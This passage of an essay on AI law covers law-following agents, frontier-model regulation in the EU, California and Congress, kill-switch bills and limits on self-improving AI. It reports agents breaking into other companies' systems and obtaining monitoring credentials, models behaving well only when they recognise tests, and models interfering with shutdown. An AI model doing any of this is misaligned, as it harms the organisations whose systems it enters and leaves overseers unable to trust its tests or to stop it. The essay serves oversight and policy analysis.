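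A rule in an agent's standing instructions may not be enough either. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as chatbots that help a company's employees buy goods and services. Financial incentives, managers' demands, pressure from employees and information about what happened to others each caused large failures. Stating the penalty for a violation could make failures worse, because it turned a legal duty into a calculation that favoured breaking the rule. The henchman in the hospital example reasoned the same way.

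All four studies tested existing models, and none trained a model to obey the law and then put it under pressure. They show that models don't reliably obey the law by default, but leave open whether training could change that. The improvement after a simple reminder is encouraging because it suggests that many agents have the necessary skill but don't use it.

### Obedience when nobody is watching

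An AI henchman, which would break the law for its principal, behaves just like a law-following agent when it expects to get caught. If regulators require a test before deployment, developers will train their agents to pass it, and that training could produce either kind of agent. The two would behave differently only when they believed that nobody would find out, which is difficult to arrange in a test because agents may recognize that they are being tested (evaluation awareness).

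Agents still break rules openly in tests, which makes their failures easier to detect for now. As their scores improve, it will become harder to tell whether they have learned to obey the law or to recognise tests. A tester could give an agent the same task with and without visible monitoring and compare the results. A difference would show that the agent's obedience depends on being watched, but finding no difference would prove little if the agent suspected a test both times.

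O'Keefe and colleagues accept that current alignment techniques do not strongly guarantee that an AI will obey, so a statute requiring agents to follow the law would face the same technical obstacle as one requiring them to be honest or harmless. It would at least give developers a clearer target, because it is much easier to test whether an agent entered a database without permission than whether it was "harmless".

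### Legal ways to lose control

The Hugging Face attack is the best example of what obedience to the law could prevent. The agents entered two companies' systems without permission, which is illegal in most countries. Agents that reliably refused to do this would have stayed out, even with the same faulty test environment and impossible tasks.

Laws on unauthorised access are especially useful for control because they let the owner of a computer system decide who may access it and for what purpose, so the legislature doesn't have to foresee every dangerous act. If a developer clearly forbids its agents to open a monitoring tool, an agent that respects the limits of its authority will not open it.

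But some routes to losing control may be legal. A human employee can resign, object to being replaced or advise a rival company, and an AI agent that did the same could become very hard to manage. It is also unclear how the Fictive Approach applies to an agent that copies itself onto a thousand servers it has permission to use, since no human can do that. The Institute for Law & AI accepts that the approach can't work for laws that apply only to AI. Legislatures would have to write new duties for agents, such as not copying themselves without permission and not resisting shutdown. Existing law can therefore supply only part of what an AI should be aligned to, and it leaves out some of the rules that matter most for control.

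People could also lose control gradually without anyone breaking the law. If thousands of companies each hand their purchasing, hiring and investment decisions to AI agents, every contract may be valid while people lose the ability to take those decisions back. Training agents to obey the law would do little to prevent this, because the people handing over power would be acting legally.

Obedience to the law works best alongside ordinary security, even where the law is clear. If the clinic had cancelled the nurse's old login, a henchman could not have used it either.

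## Duties on developers to test for and reduce misalignment

Researchers have no agreed method for aligning a model, so a regulator can't easily check whether a developer has done it. Most laws on frontier models therefore leave the method to the developer and require a process instead. The developer must look for dangers, test for them, respond to the results and report what it found. Such a duty improves alignment only if the tests can reveal misalignment and the results change what the developer does.

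### From risk to report in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets out an unusually detailed process. It places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Under Article 55, these providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

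The article is short, so the EU's code of practice supplies the detail. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act in some other way.

Suppose a developer wants to sell banks an agent that maintains their computer systems. The code would take it through five steps:

1. **Identify the risk.** Loss of control is one of four risks that every signatory must consider. The developer describes how it could happen. The agent might, for example, switch off a bank's activity logs because they slow its work.
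2. **Evaluate the model.** The developer tests whether the agent can switch off the logs unnoticed and whether it tends to. The code also asks it to guard against a model that deceives its testers, and usually to bring in independent evaluators.
3. **Set acceptance criteria.** The developer decides how much risk it will accept and adds a safety margin. It might refuse to release an agent that switches off the logs in more than one trial in 1,000. The code doesn't supply that number.
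4. **Mitigate.** If the agent fails, the developer can retrain it, restrict its permissions or add a monitor, and then test it again. It shouldn't release the agent while the risk remains unacceptable.
5. **Report.** The developer sends a report on the model to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. It must also report later incidents, within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

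These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only in August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and order providers to reduce risks. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The early stages of enforcement are hard to follow from outside, because the AI Office can talk privately with a developer before it formally requests information.

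### California, New York and China

California's SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. The law, listed in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and must publish a safety framework explaining how they approach ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the use of outside assessors and the security of model weights.

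The tenth subject comes closest to alignment. A large developer must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from its internal use of a model, including the risk that the model circumvents oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks.

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and forbids materially false statements about whether they do, but it doesn't require any particular test. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, though they must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each new model.

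| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | China's Interim Measures and GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Providers of models with systemic risk on the EU market | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for large ones | Much the same as California | Providers of generative AI services to the public |
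| **What they publish** | Under the code, summaries of frameworks and model reports where needed | A framework and a report on each new model | Much the same as California | Little about safety; they file assessments with regulators |
| **Tests** | Evaluations for at least four named risks | Whatever the developer's framework promises | Much the same as California | Content tests with fixed samples and pass marks |
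| **Outside checks** | Independent evaluators in most cases, under the code | None required | None required | None required; providers may assess themselves |
| **Incident reports** | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours | Providers report illegal content that they discover |
| **Largest penalty** | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Suspension of the service, and penalties under other laws |
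| **Start** | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2023; the standard, November 2025 |

Only the Chinese rules set pass marks, and those apply to a model's outputs rather than an agent's actions. The European and American rules cover the more dangerous behaviour but let developers set their own pass marks.

A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in the EU, but at most $1 million, or 0.005% of its revenue, for one violation of SB 53. It would probably obey SB 53 more to protect its reputation than to avoid the fine.

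Other states have followed California. Illinois has its own frontier-safety statute, SB 315. In Utah, Republican lawmaker Doug Fiefia proposed HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a state House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader opposing it.

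Two California bills from 2025 addressed the lack of outside checks. As introduced, SB 813 proposed that the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits. This would reward them for accepting inspection, but a certificate from a careless inspector could protect a company that deserved to lose in court. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, with rules to keep them independent.

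### What the FRONTIER Act would add

In July 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill that would require larger developers to undergo outside checks. It would apply to models above the same 10²⁶ threshold and divide their developers into three tiers, each with its own duties and those of the tiers below it.

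| Tier | Revenue and AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a framework, register, and hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed independent verification organisation |

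*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, quotes another sponsor, Scott Franklin, praising the bill's spending test for sparing start-ups. A developer must also meet a revenue test to move up a tier, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion of its investors' money on training and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to write a framework. SB 53 has the same gap because it uses revenue to decide which developers count as large.

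The annual auditor would check whether a developer followed its own framework, and the verification organisation would also check whether that framework is good enough. A developer that promised very little in its framework could therefore pass every audit and still fail the verification.

The verifier would use a cost-benefit test to judge whether a framework is good enough. A developer must reduce risk until the model's expected benefits exceed the expected losses from catastrophe. Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $200 billion and a loss of control would cost $10 trillion. If the chance of losing control is 1%, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 3%, the expected loss is $300 billion and it fails. Nobody can currently measure the probability of losing control well enough to tell 1% from 3%, so the result would depend heavily on the verifier's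 judgment.

The bill gives verifiers some reason to be strict. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license them, and would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer didn't carry out. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue an emergency order. Developers could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

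However, developers would choose their own verifiers, and a verifier known for being strict might lose business. The bill requires independence from the AI industry, bars developers from tying an auditor's pay to the result, and requires an annual report to Congress on the verification market. A regulator that assigned verifiers to developers would more directly remove the incentive to be lenient.

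Unlike SB 53, the federal bill would require developers to report a loss of control even if it injures nobody. Under the bill, OpenAI could not have argued that the incident at Hugging Face was exempt from reporting because nobody was hurt. It could still have disputed that it had lost control, because the bill doesn't define the term.

The other provision is a weakness because the Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. As training methods improve, developers may build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and Congress would have to pass a new law to cover it. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

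Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, considers the bill better than the June draft but objects that it would give whistleblowers no way to report a violation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft included protections for employees who reported problems.

### A federal floor or a ceiling

The most disputed part of the FRONTIER Act is its effect on the states. A federal law can be a *ceiling*, which prevents states from demanding more than it does, or a *floor*, which lets them add to its requirements. If Congress gave developers ten days to report an incident and a state gave them three, the state's rule would survive only if the federal law were a floor.

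Under the July bill, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. The word "new" made it unclear whether the clause covered SB 53, which was already in force, but Trahan's office said the clause was aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois. States would keep their general laws, their rules for people who use AI and their protections for children.

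In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and putting some states' broadband funding at risk. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, replied that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

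The Federal Trade Commission also proposed a policy statement under which federal regulatory schemes would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) answered that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one before any court ruled on the lawsuits against the original.

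In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the proposal could displace all three state frontier laws. A group of 203 state lawmakers wrote to oppose it. The July bill's preemption section covered fewer subjects but had no end date.

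Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections, with at least 259 seats in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 19 November, Trahan published a new summary of the bill that changed the federal standard from a maximum to a minimum, so state laws that protect people better would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that she had not released the full text.

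Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a House floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), wants one national standard. At a debate on 1 December, he warned that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That estimate depends on the CCIA's own assumptions.

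The argument about small businesses barely applies to laws like SB 53, because very few companies train models above 10²⁶ operations. Schruers' example of conflicting rules was online age verification, but the July bill would have left state rules on that in place. Filing similar reports in three states is extra work for a developer, but it costs very little compared with training a frontier model.

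Fiefia told the same audience that states can test different approaches for Congress to learn from. He wants states to keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But he objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler, EPIC's director, said Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them.

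Matching them would be hard because neither SB 53 nor the July federal bill is stricter throughout. The federal bill has outside audits and a broader duty to report loss of control. SB 53 requires a framework to address models that circumvent oversight, which the federal bill's own list omits, though the Under Secretary could add it by regulation. A federal ceiling would remove this Californian duty. A federal floor might keep it, but someone would have to decide whether to compare the two laws as a whole or clause by clause. Comparing them clause by clause would give more protection but duplicate some requirements.

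SB 53 already offers a partial solution. California's Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule if that rule is at least as strict as the state's. A developer would then follow one procedure, and California's rule would apply again if the federal one became weaker.

While Congress argued, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). These measures resemble some of the FRONTIER Act's duties, but no court can enforce the accord.

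### How well developers keep their promises

Studies of earlier voluntary promises suggest that compliance with this one will be uneven. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on their promises to the Biden administration. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

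The researchers could score only what companies had disclosed, so a company may have scored zero because it kept quiet about its security, perhaps for good reason. The study is therefore better evidence about transparency than about safety. It also supports compulsory disclosure, since outsiders can't check a promise if the company publishes nothing about it.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the promises in twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice from every framework would have scored 52%. Some of the unmet criteria may suit aircraft or nuclear plants better than AI models, but that doesn't explain the gap between 35% and 52%, because at least one AI company had already adopted each of the practices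 needed to close it.

These results show a limitation of laws like SB 53. Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks can make them keep their commitments, but it can't strengthen weak ones. California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so for them the statute mainly prevents a retreat from what they already do.

Outsiders can't easily tell how officials have used SB 53 since the summer's incidents. Reports of critical safety incidents are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. The public therefore can't use these records to find out whether OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack or how the state responded. Confidentiality encourages companies to report candidly, but it also makes it harder for the public to notice if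 the regulator fails to act.

No study has shown that a process duty makes AI models better aligned. To show this, researchers would need to give similar agents the same hidden tests before and after a law took effect, or compare developers covered by the law with similar developers who aren't. Models change so much from year to year that even a large improvement might have another cause. SB 53 has applied for less than a year, and the RAISE Act does not apply yet.

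### What a passed test is worth

A process duty can work only as well as its tests, and developers have no accepted test of alignment. They can measure how often an agent misbehaves in particular ways, such as hiding a mistake or disabling a monitor. An agent that does neither might still do something harmful that nobody thought to test for. For example, the agents at OpenAI were taking a test of hacking ability when they showed that they were willing to attack other companies.

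Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell when it is being tested, weakens even the tests developers have. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and human judges scored 0.92. The models in that study are now old, and newer ones may well do better.

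There is evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against deception before it acted. Its rate of covert misbehaviour fell from 13% to 0.4% across a wide set of tests. But the trained model also recognised tests more often, and the researchers found that recognising a test itself reduced misbehaviour. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

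In an example with invented numbers, suppose one model in ten is misaligned. Aligned models pass a certain test 99% of the time, and misaligned models that don't recognise the test pass half the time. If a model passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls from 10% to about 5%.

Now suppose that a misaligned model recognises the test 80% of the time and always behaves well when it does. It will pass 90% of the time, so a pass lowers the chance of misalignment only from 10% to about 9%, while a failure raises it to about 53%. Tests can therefore help find misaligned models even when a pass is almost no evidence that a model is aligned. A law should require developers to act on a failure and give them little credit for a pass.

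The laws described here partly leave that choice to developers, who write their own thresholds. For example, a developer's framework might forbid internal use of an agent that disables its monitor in more than 1% of trials, and the agent might do so in 3%. Under SB 53, the developer could raise the limit to 5%, keep using the agent, and publish the change with a justification within 30 days. If the justification was honest, the developer might not have broken the law, but journalists, customers and its own staff could read the justification and object.

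Developers know more about their models than regulators do, and a fixed statutory limit could soon be out of date or measure the wrong thing. These are better reasons for letting developers propose thresholds than for letting them make the final decision. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers could reject a weak threshold, and the Under Secretary's minimum requirements could rule out some weak thresholds in advance.

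Auditors can also make the tests harder to recognise. An outside auditor could build tasks from a company's real work and keep the tasks secret, so that the developer couldn't train its model to pass them. This would require deep access to the developer's systems. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors the records, staff and systems they reasonably need, but the developer could restrict their note-taking and require them to work on its premises.

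Incident reports avoid the problem of artificial tests because they describe what agents did in real work. They can also reveal dangers that no one had thought to test for. But a developer can report only the incidents it notices. OpenAI took more than a week to discover that its agents were inside another company's systems. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident. A duty to monitor agents would therefore make the duty to report much more useful.

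Whistleblowers can help when a company notices a problem and ignores it. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for such reports. These measures might have helped at OpenAI, where one team saw some of the warning signs in late May. But those employees would first have had to realise how serious the signs were, and they may have known no more than the leaders who missed them.

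These checks give some support to the third premise, that law can state requirements which would improve alignment or preserve control, though the support is stronger for control. A regulator can establish whether a developer kept its monitor running during a test. Judging by OpenAI's own estimates, keeping it running could by itself have prevented most of the harm at Hugging Face. It is much harder to establish whether training made the agents less inclined to attack, so a duty to reduce that inclination is harder to enforce.

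### Whether strict rules spread

Some supporters of regulation expect companies to apply the strictest jurisdiction's rules everywhere. The law professor Anu Bradford called this the "Brussels effect" and examined it in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). A company that wants access to a large market has to follow that market's rules. If making a separate product for other countries costs more than following those rules worldwide, the company will sell the compliant product everywhere.

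Frontier models fit this account in some respects. Training two versions of a model is expensive, so changes to a model's weights tend to apply wherever the model is used. Pan and Xu's finding that Chinese models refuse political questions in English as well as Chinese is consistent with this. People in every country can also read a safety framework on a public website, whichever legislature required it.

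Other precautions are easy to confine to one market. A developer can add a filter only for European users, give customers elsewhere more powerful tools, or stay out of Europe. Meta announced in 2024 that, because of regulatory uncertainty, it would not offer the EU a model that handled images as well as text. Schruers warns that some services may leave American states where compliance becomes too difficult. When companies respond in these ways, strict rules protect fewer people than lawmakers hoped.

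Legislatures copy one another's rules more reliably than companies voluntarily apply those rules where the law doesn't require it. New York rewrote the RAISE Act to resemble California's SB 53, Utah's bill used the same compute threshold, and the FRONTIER Act repeats much of California's definition of catastrophic risk. Copying spreads mistakes as well as good ideas. Several bills now include a revenue test that misses well-funded laboratories with little revenue.

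The Brussels effect is weakest for models that a developer never sells. If a company keeps its most capable agent for its own research, the EU can't pressure it by threatening to exclude that agent from the European market. California's duty to assess the risks of internal use can cover the agent, but only if the company is large enough and commits to worthwhile tests in its framework.

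## Legal powers to stop, slow or ban AI systems

Tests can miss misalignment, so some people want powers that would preserve control even if alignment fails. Three American proposals from 2026 take different approaches. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government order a company to shut down a system. An outline by Anthropic's Dario Amodei would make companies wait before using a new model to help build its successor. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw the most powerful systems and pause work on other advanced ones. None had become law by early December 2026.

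### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July as H.R. 9917. It would cover a company that meets three tests:

- The computing power used to develop its AI system would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices.
- The company offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar.
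- The company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have 90 days after enactment to write the detailed rules. Companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. DHS would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

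The government could use its emergency power after a "covered incident", which companies would have to report within 15 days. An incident is covered if a system interferes with a lawful shutdown, hides what it is doing from a monitor, or does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage. A "loss-of-control scenario" also counts. The bill defines this as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which is close to what researchers call misalignment.

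The bill doesn't require anyone to be hurt, so DHS could act early. But read literally, it would treat a coding agent that searches a customer's files for an answer key as having caused a loss-of-control scenario. Companies might report thousands of trivial cases, or decide for themselves which ones to ignore. The bill also excludes structured testing and systems that a company never offers to others, so it would probably not have covered the Hugging Face attack.

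An emergency order would work like this:

1. DHS consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that a covered incident has occurred.
2. It orders a proportionate response, which can be a full shutdown.
3. The company obeys as soon as practicable, preserves the model's weights and activity records, warns users and confirms that it has complied.
4. DHS verifies this, for example by inspecting the site, and reports to Congress.
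5. The company can ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours and can ask a federal appeals court for review within 60 days. Asking DHS to reconsider doesn't suspend the order.

The bill allows fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking its rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so if most of that came from one system, paying the fine might cost less than obeying. The bill also lets the Attorney General take the company to court, which would probably be a stronger deterrent.

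Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. If it doesn't pass, he can reintroduce it with more influence, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post.

### Does an off switch need the system's cooperation?

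A *corrigible* AI system lets people correct it and shut it down. It doesn't disable its off switch or mislead the person who might use the switch. Corrigibility is narrower than full alignment, since a system with bad values could still let people stop it.

Corrigibility is difficult to build into an agent that tries to maximise a score. If the agent gets 10 points for finishing a task and none if someone shuts it down first, it has a reason to disable its off switch. If shutdown also earns 10 points, the agent gains nothing by resisting, but it has no reason to keep the switch working when it rewrites its own software or hands work to another agent. If shutdown earns 12 points, the agent has a reason to misbehave so that someone shuts it down. Nate Soares and colleagues examined this problem in a 2015 paper, *Corrigibility*, and found no fully satisfactory solution.

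Current models don't simply maximise a fixed score, so the example may not describe them well. In laboratory tests, however, some models have interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, although results vary greatly with the model and its instructions.

A shutdown law that depended on corrigible models would assume that developers had already solved part of the alignment problem. The Kill Switch bill mostly avoids this assumption, because a company can stop its servers whatever the model is inclined to do. But for the switch to work, someone must notice the problem, the model must run only on computers the company can reach, and the model must be unable to tamper with the switch or manipulate the people who operate it.

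OpenAI failed to meet the first condition for more than a week in July. The last condition was also less secure than it should have been, because the agents had obtained credentials for a monitoring tool. OpenAI could still stop the agents, but more capable ones with the same access might be able to prevent it from doing so.

A shutdown duty therefore relies more on containment than on alignment. This is an advantage while ordinary security can contain the systems, but the advantage will shrink if their abilities grow faster than security improves. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that in September Lieu publicly asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic could turn off its models "now and in the future". A developer might be able to certify this for its current models, but it can't test whether a shutdown switch will work on models that haven't been built.

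DHS could make the duty more useful by requiring regular drills in which the company shuts down a live system while testers, and an agent instructed to resist, try to prevent the shutdown. The bill requires a "technical capability" and directs DHS to publish voluntary standards, but doesn't itself require drills.

Officials may also misuse the switch. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, raises this objection to Amodei's outline. He complains that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). The Kill Switch bill partly addresses this through court review and reports to Congress. But a company could be offline for days before a judge looked at the order, and suspending the order during an appeal would make it useless in an emergency. Congress could instead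 make each order expire after a few days unless a court extends it.

### Copies that nobody can recall

An off switch works best on a *hosted* model, which customers use by sending requests to computers the company controls or rents. In June 2026, the Commerce Department put export controls on two of Anthropic's hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, and Anthropic then restored the models.

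The government could therefore already force a hosted model offline, but it would be using a law made for another purpose, and every user would lose access. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that there is still no law guaranteeing that companies can shut down a system if they lose control of it.

Neither the developer nor the government can recall a model whose weights are public. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model, change it and pass it on. A government could order websites to remove the files and cloud companies to stop running the model. These orders would limit the model's use if it needs expensive hardware, but private copies would remain.

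The Kill Switch bill would do little to stop a model once its weights are public. A company that earned $500 million by hosting such a model would have to be able to stop its own copy, but that wouldn't affect copies run by others. DHS would have to consider how companies release model weights when it updates the bill's definitions, but the bill doesn't restrict publishing them.

A ban on publishing weights would preserve the ability to shut models down, but it would take tools away from defenders. Hugging Face, for example, relied on an openly available model to analyse the July attack. A narrower rule would require a review before a developer publishes the weights of a very capable model, because a refusal cannot be fully effective after publication.

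A company may also be unable to recall a hosted model if someone steals a copy. UA.News reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. The Kill Switch bill treats a system's unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss of control. It is sensible to intervene then, because the company can still shut the system down completely until a copy leaves its computers.

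### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable successors with less and less human work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers already ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Anthropic says that AI can't yet build its successors without people, and that it isn't inevitable that it will. If it did, each model could arrive before anyone understood the previous one.

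Amodei's outline of 30 November 2026 contains five principles for a law, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes in detail:

- **Risk assessment:** companies assess a frontier model when they start to train it and when they start to use it internally, as well as for its public release. They also disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and audits:** the government or licensed third parties examine models, and the authorities can block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
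- **Embedded evaluators:** independent experts get access similar to an employee's, so that they can check how a company applies its safeguards.
- **A waiting period:** a company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The regulator can extend the wait.
- **Safety standards tied to capability:** the authorities can stop the training or deployment of a model that reaches a certain level of capability without matching safeguards.

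These rules would apply to internal use, so they could cover a prototype that a company never sells. Anthropic's framework from June 2026 could also cover well-funded laboratories that earn little. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

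Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. In an invented example, a company needs eight months to build its next model, and each new model halves the time needed for the one after it. The table shows how many months the company takes to build several generations if it stops all work on the next model during each wait.

| Generations built | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
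|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 14 | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| Five | 15.5 | 17.5 | 23.5 | 27.5 |
| Eight | 15.9 | 19.4 | 29.9 | 36.9 |

Without a wait, the last three generations together take less than two weeks. A 90-day wait spreads them over more than nine months. The wait therefore matters little while people do most of the work, but much more if self-improvement becomes rapid. The real delay would be shorter, because a company could continue its research with an older model.

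Amodei thinks one or two extra years spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In Gan's model, delay also reduced the risk, but a one-year delay left most of it in place.

Several critics consider the outline too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, says in Common Dreams that nothing in it would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. The table partly supports him, since even a 90-day wait allows four generations of models a year. Amodei would presumably answer that the regulator can extend the wait, but it has to find a reason to do so before the next model arrives.

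Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that case-by-case regulation will fail because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. They fear that companies would continue to act dangerously, but with official approval. This is a serious objection to the power to block individual models, but a weaker one to the waiting period, which begins when training ends and doesn't require anyone to prove that a model is dangerous. Someone would still have to decide which models are "much more capable", though, and a company could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps.

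The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, disputes Amodei's assumption that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. A fixed wait of 90 days may be enough to find and fix a fault if alignment mainly needs thorough engineering, but if it needs a scientific discovery, the wait may end before anyone makes one. Researchers don't know which is true, so a law should let the regulator extend the wait until the developer meets a stated safety standard.

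Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the company has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei has promised to make legislation one of his top priorities. No member of Congress had turned his outline into a bill by early December, so Anthropic hadn't yet had to decide whether to support one.

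### A ban on something nobody has built

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further. It would permanently prohibit "superintelligence" and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would pause development of advanced AI until the department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. After that, developers would need approval before deploying an advanced system.

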